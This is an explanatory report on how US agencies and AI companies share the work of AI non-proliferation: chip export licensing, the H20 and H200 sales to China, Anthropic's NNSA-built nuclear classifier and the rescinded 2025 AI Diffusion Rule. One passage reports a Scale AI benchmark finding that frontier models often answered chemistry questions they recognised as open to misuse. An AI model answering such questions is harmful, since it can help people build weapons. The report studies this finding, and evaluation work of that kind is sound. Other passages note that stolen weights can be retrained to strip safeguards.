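# How US agencies and AI companies divide the work of AI non-proliferation

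## What AI non-proliferation means and which agencies and companies share the work

AI non-proliferation is the effort to limit the spread of dangerous AI capabilities and of the chips, model weights and know-how that produce them. Governments worry most about capabilities that could help hostile states, criminals or terrorists break into computer systems on a large scale or build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The term comes from nuclear policy, where non-proliferation means keeping nuclear weapons from countries that do not have them and from anyone who might steal or improvise one.

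In the United States, several federal agencies and AI companies share this work. The Commerce Department licenses exports of AI chips and tests AI models. The departments of State, Defense and Energy advise on those licences and have their own powers, and during 2026 the intelligence agencies took on a growing share of the work. AI providers do much of the rest. These are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that develop the most capable models (frontier models) or sell access to them. The arrangement rests on export-control statutes, a series of presidential orders and a number of voluntary agreements, and nobody planned it as a whole.

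### Four ways a capability can spread

A dangerous capability can reach new hands as hardware, as a file, in people's heads or over an internet connection.

The hardware consists of AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large models. Because chips are physical objects, a government can require a licence before they cross a border and can, in principle, send an inspector to count them.

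A trained model is stored in a file of weights, the numbers it learned during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer's knowledge and retrain it to remove the safeguards. A thief can copy the weights, or a developer can release an open-weight model by publishing them for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies once the weights are published.

Know-how covers training methods, research ideas and the experience of engineers who have built such systems. It spreads through papers and when people change jobs. US law restricts some of it through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it.

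Access is the usual way to use a commercial model. The customer sends a request, the model runs on computers that the provider controls, and only the answer comes back. The provider can refuse a customer, watch for misuse and close an account. But a competitor can still collect enough answers to train its own model, which is called distillation.

These differences largely determine who can act. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but they can't see conversations with a chatbot. The chatbot's provider can see them, though it knows little about where shipped chips end up.

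### The comparison with nuclear material

Asterisk's *The puzzle of non-proliferation* recounts a 1960s forecast by Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, that eight more states, including Sweden and Japan, might have nuclear weapons by 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, worked together to prevent this, which led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

Several writers have proposed something similar for AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched a treaty under which only states with certified rules for frontier models could import advanced chips. The version closest to the American debate is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data and testing company Scale AI. The paper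 made non-proliferation one part of a wider plan, alongside deterrence between the great powers and economic competitiveness, and divided non-proliferation into three kinds of security.

Compute security would mean controlling chips the way governments control enriched uranium. Every sale of a high-end chip would need a licence naming the recipient, and even trusted buyers would have to report each resale or move. Inspectors would check declared stocks against the chips in the data centre, and owners would have to prove that they had destroyed any chips they declared obsolete. A chip can also estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals to known landmarks. That is precise enough to identify the country, so the chip could shut down in a country where it isn't allowed.

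Information security protects weights and research ideas. The three authors deliberately set a modest goal of stopping well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, but not a superpower's spies. They argued that stopping those spies would require driving out much of the workforce, because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers in most US AI companies. They compared published weights to a bioweapon recipe, which is "irreversibly proliferated" once it is out.

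AI security covers access, which includes training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering their inputs and outputs, and checking customers' identities so that a virologist with a legitimate need can get help that an anonymous account cannot. Hendrycks and his co-authors also wanted mandatory government tests of these safeguards, which the United States has not adopted.

The case for starting with chips rests on a correlation between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as over 95%. The correlation means that models built with more computing power tend to score higher, but it doesn't establish how many chips a given capability needs, and that number falls as training methods improve. Nobody has found a minimum for AI comparable to the minimum amount of fissile material that physics requires for a bomb.

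AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, makes this objection and two others. AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses, whereas nuclear technology matters most to world politics as a weapon. AI's strategic value also depends on how advanced it is, whereas even an old, crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position. The commentary's main objection is that AI has no input like plutonium that a few suppliers can withhold. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite the controls.

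Belfield's figures on chip supply support the opposite conclusion. He found that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Belfield is describing the newest chips, which matter for training the next frontier model, and he concedes that his case weakens if better algorithms reduce the need for them. The commentary is about what a criminal or an army needs in practice, and a freely downloadable model a little behind the frontier may be enough for that. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival, perhaps by a useful margin, without permanently denying it the capability. Delay is worth more with AI than with a weapon that a state either has or lacks, because AI's value comes in degrees.

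The nuclear analogy is weakest for model weights, because they can be copied. Missing uranium leaves a gap in the stock, whereas a thief can take a copy of a model and leave the original in place. Theft is also not the only danger. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect that under light government oversight, companies will by default release highly capable models openly.

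Keeping a technology from a large economy with its own chip industry is much harder than keeping it from a terrorist cell. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to keep AI from terrorists and small pariah states, and hoped that China would guard its own chips for the same reason that Russia guards its uranium. American chip controls instead target China itself.

### Research, recommendation and enforcement

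Containing a capability takes three kinds of work: research to find out what is dangerous, recommendations on what to restrict, and enforcement of those restrictions. An arrangement between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, involves all three.

Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but much of the knowledge needed to judge its answers is secret. NNSA staff did the research, probing Claude models in a secure environment for a year, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. The agency then recommended what to look for, giving Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about reactors, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed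 the company to use it. Anthropic handled enforcement by turning the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations, and running it on a share of Claude's traffic.

The NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. In real traffic, news from the Middle East did set off false alarms, which a second tool corrected by reviewing flagged conversations together. Anthropic reported the scores itself, from a preliminary test, and they are weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against a patient user who disguises the question. The method also depends on the provider running the model, because with open weights there is no traffic for Anthropic or anyone else to monitor.

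Several bodies can also share a single task. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that when Scale AI built a chemistry test for the Commerce Department's testing centre, the government chose the subject and the company produced the 600 questions. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that those which recognised a question as open to misuse usually still answered it. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said it had to remain the government's job to draw conclusions and make policy.

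### Who holds which power

The bodies involved hold different kinds of authority. *US Federal Agencies*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, describes the civilian offices as they stood in 2024. The main addition since then is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

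| Body | What it can do | Statute or order | Main interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses, AI chips included; issues export licences | Export Control Reform Act of 2018; International Emergency Economic Powers Act; Export Administration Regulations | Denying adversaries useful technology at a bearable cost to US sellers |
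| Commerce: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models by agreement with their developers | Direction of the Commerce Secretary; consulting role for its parent agency under Order 14409 | Sound measurement; US leadership in standards |
| Commerce: International Trade Administration | Promotes exports, studies supply chains, supports trade agreements | Executive Order 14320 of July 2025, on exporting American AI | Sales abroad |
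| State: arms control and non-proliferation staff, diplomats, munitions licensing | Negotiates with other governments; advises on chip licences; licenses arms exports | Arms Export Control Act; International Traffic in Arms Regulations | Alliances and treaties |
| Defense: technology security reviewers and buyers | Advises on chip licences; sets terms for the AI it buys | Executive Order 12981 on licence review; federal procurement law | Military advantage |
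| Defense: National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models exceed a classified threshold of hacking ability | Executive Order 14409 | Early sight of capabilities useful for attack and defence |
| Energy, including the NNSA | Supplies nuclear expertise and laboratories; advises on licences | Atomic Energy Act of 1954; National Nuclear Security Administration Act | Guarding weapons secrets |
| US Agency for International Development (USAID), closed July 2025 | Funded foreign aid | Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 | Development and goodwill abroad |
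| Treasury | Sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws; runs financial sanctions | Executive Order 14409; International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Safety of the financial system |
| Director of National Intelligence | Co-leads the White House task force; works with industry on security | President's announcement of October 2026; National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Warning of foreign threats |
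| AI providers | Build safeguards, check customers, guard weights, decide on release | Their own contracts and terms of use; export law binds them too | Revenue, reputation and a lead over competitors |

Few of these bodies can forbid anything. BIS holds most of the power to block chip sales abroad, while CAISI and the NNSA need companies' consent to test their models. Even if the NSA director finds that a model exceeds the threshold, the finding does not block its release, because Order 14409 does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer can decline to take part.

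BIS also has a small budget for its responsibilities. It requested $223 million for 2025. The request for the NNSA office that works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons was nearly $2.5 billion, about eleven times as much.

The interests in the last column conflict, sometimes within one department. Commerce contains both the bureau that restricts technology exports and the one that promotes them. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes its secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying of AI models in 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it". CAISI is instructed to resist foreign rules that burden American companies, though its own findings might justify rules at home. The Defense Department (officially also the Department of War since September 2025) wants its own forces to have the best models and rivals to go without them. Providers have commercial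 reasons to guard their weights, which are expensive to produce, but they make their money by selling access widely. A company that submits to testing may also face probing questions about how it built its model.

Agencies pool their expertise through a task force on testing for national security risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency within Commerce, announced it in November 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The task force began with specialists from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 it drew on more than ten agencies.

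The list of participating agencies has changed quickly. USAID is gone, and Order 14409 brought in the NSA and Treasury. The choice of Treasury surprised the trade publication TechTarget, which had expected the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, to lead the clearinghouse. TechTarget read the decision as a sign of concern for banks. An earlier White House plan had given a similar project to Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy*. By August 2026 the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. In October President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition agency, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence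 Force", according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has meanwhile weakened. NIST's page still describes it as industry's primary point of contact in government. But in November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House.

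## How four departments decide on licences to export AI chips

An American company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to a customer in China must apply to BIS, which consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy before it answers. The rules for this consultation come from President Clinton's *Executive Order 12981* (1995), which let the other departments review any licence application and set a timetable for settling disagreements. In his message to Congress about the order, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), Clinton promised exporters a more efficient and transparent process that would still protect national security. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that now governs civilian export controls, left the procedure in place.

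### The referral and appeal procedure

BIS has nine days after registering an application to check it, ask for missing information and send it to the other departments. A department can tell BIS that it doesn't need to see certain types of application, and BIS can then decide those without consulting that department.

Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give its reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation behind them. A department that misses the deadline or leaves out the legal grounds counts as having no objection.

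The Bureau of Industry and Security's current regulation, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, lists each department's main concerns. Defense mainly reviews items controlled for national security and regional stability, and Energy mainly reviews items with nuclear uses. State covers all three areas and others. AI chips are controlled mainly for national security and regional stability, so they concern Defense and State more than Energy, but Energy's vote counts the same.

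When the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, where all four have a seat. The Commerce Secretary appoints its chair, who decides alone after considering the departments' recommendations and anything the applicant says in person. The 2018 Act allows a majority vote instead for a few technologies, such as the hot section of jet engines. A department that objects to the chair's decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which consists of assistant secretaries. The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, which consists of the cabinet secretaries. Both bodies decide by majority, with one vote for each department. The CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff send representatives who cannot vote. The 1995 order also gave a vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the State Department absorbed in 1999.

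| Step | Who acts, and how | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | State, Defense and Energy, each for itself | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce appointee, decides alone | 14 | 53 |
| First appeal | A Senate-confirmed official of the objecting department signs | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote; an assistant secretary of Commerce chairs | 11 | 69 |
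| Second appeal | The head of the objecting department signs | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote; the Commerce Secretary chairs | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | The head of the objecting department signs | 5 | 90 |

The order sets no deadline for the President. The 90 days allowed before a case reaches the President can also run longer, because the clock stops while BIS waits for information from the applicant, has officials check a foreign buyer or negotiates conditions. BIS's description of the committee, *Operating Committee (OC)*, gives the chair's 14 days as an average, although the order makes them a limit. A company harmed by a delay cannot sue under the order, which creates no rights for anyone outside the government.

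### An invented application, day by day

Suppose a company called Larch Chips applies to sell 20,000 AI chips to a Chinese cloud provider. BIS favours the sale, but Defense opposes it because the buyer also works for the Chinese military.

BIS registers the application on day 0 and refers it on day 9. On day 39, the last day allowed, Defense recommends denial and cites its legal grounds. State recommends approval with conditions. Energy hasn't replied, so it counts as having no objection. The Operating Committee takes up the dispute, and on day 53 its chair approves the sale.

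If Defense does nothing, that decision becomes final on day 58 and Larch gets its licence. Defense therefore gets a Senate-confirmed official to sign an appeal, and the Advisory Committee votes on day 69. Commerce is certain to vote for the sale, so Defense needs both State and Energy for a majority. If only State voted with Defense, the vote would be two to two, and the order has no rule for a tie on a licence. A related committee rules on individual foreign buyers, and its regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, send a case up a level if the committee doesn't reach a majority in time. In this case State is satisfied with its conditions, Energy sides with Commerce, and Defense loses by three votes to one.

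The dispute is over a single sale of 20,000 chips. By day 74 the Secretary of Defense must personally write to the Commerce Secretary, who will chair the next hearing. The same four departments vote again on day 85, and none has changed sides. The Secretary of Defense's only remaining option is to write to the President by day 90.

If the positions are reversed, and Defense wants the sale but BIS doesn't, the chair refuses the licence on day 53 and Defense again has to find the votes and signatures to overturn the decision. Commerce can let the deadlines pass in both cases, because the chair has already given it the result it wanted. The other departments can overrule Commerce only by acting together or by using up some of a cabinet secretary's influence with the President.

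Defense still has some bargaining power, even though it lost every vote. Its objection can delay Larch's licence by 51 days, from day 39 to day 90, or longer if the President is slow to decide. Chips lose value quickly, so Larch may accept tighter conditions to avoid the wait, and BIS may offer them to keep the case out of the committees.

### The H20 and the payment to the government

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, keeping its performance just under the American limits of 2023. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip there. It did so in an is-informed letter, a private notice that bypasses the referral procedure. The administration reversed the decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, and told the company to expect licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of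 its revenue from H20 sales in China, and that its competitor AMD would pay the same share on a similar chip. Trump said that he had first asked for 20%. The President and Nvidia had already settled the main question, whether the company could sell the H20 in China, before the departments had individual applications to review.

The payment raised two legal objections. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. But a company that has just obtained permission to sell has little reason to challenge the terms in court, and it is unclear who else could show the direct injury needed to sue. The deal brought in little money because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

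### The H200 decision

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 dates from 2023 and is one generation behind Nvidia's main Blackwell line, but it is much more powerful than the H20. The government's share this time was 25%, and according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), it now takes the form of a tariff on the chips when they enter the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan to China. An import tariff avoids the literal wording of the constitutional ban on export taxes. A court might still ask whether the tariff is in effect an export tax, since the chips enter the country only to leave it again.

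In January 2026, BIS changed its rules to match the President's decision, so that it would judge each such application separately instead of presuming that it would refuse. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main conditions. The exports must not reduce supply for American customers, the Chinese buyer must have its own screening procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Testing also brings the chips into the country, where customs officers can collect the tariff.

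Huang argued that restrictions help Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, build a protected market, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the United States should not sell China any powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that controls on chipmaking equipment and memory had kept Chinese factories from making AI chips at scale. It cited a report that Beijing was rationing factory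 capacity to favour Huawei.

China's actions since then have weakened Huang's argument. It restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, although its own companies wanted more computing power. China can protect its chipmakers even when the US allows exports. The H200 episode gives little sign that lifting an American ban changes this policy, though Huang could answer that bans make the policy easier to defend within China.

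The other departments' advice is only partly public. According to the Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that State takes part in reviewing every advanced-chip licence, including those for the H200, and that the administration had "struck the right balance". Crosley (2026) wrote in *The H200 Paradox*, on an infrastructure vendor's blog, that State was holding up 400,000 chips that Commerce had cleared. The post is weak evidence against an under secretary's on-the-record statement, although both accounts could be true, since a department can support a policy and still resist particular sales.

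The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two anonymous sources cited in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) said that in some cases he told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. If they are right, Kessler did not necessarily break the rules, because Order 12981 lets Commerce override another department's objection if that department doesn't appeal or loses its appeal.

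The President's announcement of H200 sales also limited what a department could achieve by appealing, because he would decide the final appeal. A department that opposed the sales in principle would have been asking him to go back on his own announcement, but it could still argue that a particular buyer was unsafe.

### How many chips BIS approved, and how long it took

Licensing records are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a clause in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records for Nvidia and AMD chips bound for China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history.

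The companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and between December 2025 and May 2026 BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent could each buy 150,000, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. Alibaba could buy 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. The 26% is a share of chips, not applications, and some of the remaining requests may have been pending rather than refused.

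BIS's tables of 11 May marked these sales as "approved, not shipped". The chips in fact moved very slowly:

- In February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).
- In July Kessler called exports so far "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports.
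- In August the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences, although most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, wrote James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
- In the quarter that ended on 25 October Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China.
- On 17 November Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, said that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

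Kress didn't give a reason. By then the American licence was no longer the main obstacle. Earlier that month, about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into mainland China in large numbers, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne cites.

An Nvidia spokesman said that review and licensing took "more than half a year", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That is about twice the 90 days in the order, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke the order, because time spent negotiating conditions doesn't count towards the limit. In August 2025 Reuters reported that turmoil inside BIS had left thousands of applications stuck, for exports of all kinds.

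### Whether Commerce has too much weight

Critics of the H200 approvals think Commerce pushed them through. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said BIS appeared to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny". Chris McGuire, a former US official, pointed out that more than 30% of the chips were for firms on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. That matches the published figures, in which Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together account for about 31%. But Defense added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, so the overlap doesn't show that BIS ignored a warning it had at the time.

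According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion to another user as "low" in every application. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said two companies named in Nvidia's applications were fake. The regulation requires BIS to assess the reliability of each party to a sale and to consult intelligence, so it was not supposed to rely on the seller's own rating. If it did, referring the applications to the other departments would not have helped much, because they start from the file that BIS sends them.

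Commerce's influence also extends beyond licences. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, describe a dispute over companies that officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The heads of Treasury, Defense and State and the US Trade Representative wanted to restrict the companies, but Lutnick resisted. Trump sided against Lutnick three times in 2026, according to six unnamed officials, but Commerce had not acted by 11 November. A Commerce spokesperson denied part of the account and did not comment on the rest. Order 12981's timetable didn't apply because the dispute didn't involve a licence. The episode suggests that the department responsible for issuing a restriction can delay it even after the President sides against that department.

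BIS replies that several agencies consult on its decisions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought that approving about one chip in four suggested a working process rather than automatic approval. Commerce also has a constitutional point in its favour, since Kessler and Lutnick work for a President who wanted these sales, and officials who carry out his policy over a colleague's objection are doing their job. Moving the Operating Committee's chair to another department would not have changed the policy, even if it was wrong.

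Exporters have the opposite complaint, that too many departments can hold up a sale. One disagreement, even over a condition, sends an application to the Operating Committee, and each request for more information pauses the review deadline. A foreign competitor can win the sale in the meantime. Under the executive order, silence counts as consent and an objection needs legal grounds, so a department cannot block a licence by ignoring the application. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives the exporters' complaint limited support. BIS's internal troubles explain much of the general backlog, and Beijing's import limits explain most of what happened to the H200 after May. State's alleged hold on the chips would be the best example of the delay exporters describe, but the only source for it here is the vendor's blog.

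The evidence that Commerce dominates is stronger, because it comes partly from the text of the order. It is still unclear how often the other departments wanted to stop an H200 sale and gave up. Lawmakers may learn more from Lutnick, who is due to testify to senators on 17 December, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia's China-Related Chip Risks* (2026).

Mast's proposed AI Overwatch Act would make Congress a further check. It would require the government to notify Congress of any sale to an adversary of a chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Congress already uses a similar procedure for arms sales. The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Meeks praised the compromise, and Mast said the final text drew partly on technical advice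 from the Trump administration, according to Roll Call (2026). By July the Senate Armed Services Committee had added the act to the annual defence bill, Forkast reports.

Under the bill, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution. The President could veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Congress could rarely stop a sale he wanted. But Congress would learn of each sale before the chips were shipped. In 2026, the public saw the figures six months after BIS approved the sales.

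## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and the country deals that replaced it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licensed chip sales to China case by case, but Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries or buy them through foreign subsidiaries. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS tried to close those routes with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exemptions for sales that officials considered safe. It would also have imposed the first US export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*.

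The rule grew partly out of a slow negotiation with the United Arab Emirates. Winter-Levy (2025) explains in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* that since 2023 the UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed licences for the best chips because of their ties with China. Washington granted some licences only after months of talks, in which the Emirati technology company G42 agreed to divest from Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. American officials liked the result but did not want to repeat the process country by country.

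Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration dropped the rule two days earlier, so claims about its effects, whether for or against the rule, are predictions.

### Three tiers of countries

The rule sorted countries into three groups, which commentators call tiers.

| Tier | Members | Advanced chips | Closed model weights above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence for local companies that certify how they will use the chips | No licence if the recipient meets security conditions |
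| Two | All other countries, including India, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Limited quantities, with more for approved companies | Presumed refusal, except for companies with headquarters in tier one |
| Three | Macau and 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Presumed refusal, as before | Presumed refusal |

The chip allowances applied mainly to tier two. BIS stated them in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The law firm Perkins Coie converted the national cap of 790 million into roughly 50,000 high-end chips. At the same rate, the main allowances were:

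- about 1,700 chips a year for any single buyer, without a licence;
- about 50,000 chips for a whole country through 2027, under ordinary licences, or twice that if its government gave Washington security assurances;
- about 40,000 chips per country for a "national validated end user", a company that had accepted security conditions, rising to 320,000 by 2027 and not counted against the country's cap.

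A company from tier one could instead become a "universal validated end user" and build data centres in most of the world under one authorisation. It could place no more than 25% of its computing power in countries outside tier one, and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. BIS set the allowances for national validated end users to lag about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

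BIS set the threshold for controlling model weights at 10^26 training operations. The count included later fine-tuning but not data collection or preparation. No existing model met the threshold, according to Winter-Levy. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US rules. It didn't restrict access over the internet, so a customer in Brazil could still use an American model running in Virginia.

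BIS exempted open-weight models. It judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies currently outweighed the risks, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to divert them. The threshold for controlling closed models could thus rise as open models improved.

To gain validated status, data-centre operators had to agree not to transfer chips without permission and to disclose any business with tier-three governments and militaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security barred them from having investors from tier-three countries, except for holdings below 1% or $1 million in companies listed on a tier-one exchange. National validated users also had to make physical and cyber security commitments that officials could verify, and promise not to use the chips for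 abuses such as mass surveillance.

### How the rule divided the work

BIS wrote the rule after a year of study with State, Defense, Energy and the intelligence agencies. Under the rule, BIS would have issued the licences, counted each country's chips from purchase orders and published the totals. State, Defense and Energy would have examined applications for validated status and met with BIS every year to consider later allowances.

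The State and Commerce Departments were to lead talks with governments that wanted a higher cap. The regulation includes a list for countries that had given the necessary assurances, but the list was empty in July 2025 (CustomsMobile, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740*, 2025).

Under the rule, the AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in June 2025) was to work with the Department of Energy to identify the most capable open-weight model. Their finding would have determined which closed models were exempt from export controls, while the institute's voluntary tests had no such legal effect.

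Companies would have done much of the daily checking. A tier-one buyer had to certify that it would neither pass on the chips nor rent out enough computing power for an outsider to train a controlled model. A cloud provider helping a tier-two or tier-three company train such a model was supposed to ask whether the company planned to export the weights. This suited a bureau with few inspectors, but much of it depended on buyers telling the truth.

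### Why the administration withdrew it

On 13 May 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told his staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

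The diplomatic complaint had merit because tier two included 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the European Union's 27. The European Commission objected as soon as the rule was published, arguing that it was in America's interest to let the whole EU buy chips without limits. Chips can move freely within the EU's single market, so a cap on Poland but not on Germany would have been awkward to enforce as well as insulting. Tier two also included India, which the US was courting as a partner against China.

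Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, which Oracle called "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both had sales to protect, but they also argued that countries facing caps and paperwork would turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, and that the United States would lose most of the world market. Microsoft's objection was narrower. Its president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to remove the limits on quantity but keep the security standards.

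The officials who wrote the rule had considered the argument about Chinese competition and rejected it. They saw no evidence that China could export AI chips in large numbers while it was still smuggling and stockpiling foreign ones. They expected countries with no other supplier to accept American terms, at least for some years. Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, who later opposed the H200 sales, praised the approach, and the House Select Committee on the CCP urged the Biden administration to go ahead.

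In 2025 the Biden administration had better evidence about Chinese chip supply than the rule's critics did, though its case would weaken as China's factories improved. But the scarcity of Chinese chips did not justify how the rule sorted countries. The administration could have moved Portugal and Poland into tier one without giving up its leverage over the Gulf.

BIS promised one regulation to repeal the rule formally and another to replace it. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, last checked on 26 August 2026, still contained the conditions for data-centre operators, 15 months after BIS had stopped enforcing them. On the day of the announcement, BIS also issued guidance on Huawei's chips, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and the signs of diversion. In *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the law firm Morrison Foerster interpreted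 this as a trade that opened more countries to American companies but required those companies to do more checking. A further chip rule followed in November 2026.

### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The withdrawal left the 2023 licence requirement for the Gulf in place, so the US government could still use licences as leverage. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reported that the replacement policy might become part of tariff negotiations. President Trump was in Riyadh on the day of the announcement, and the first large deals came during that trip.

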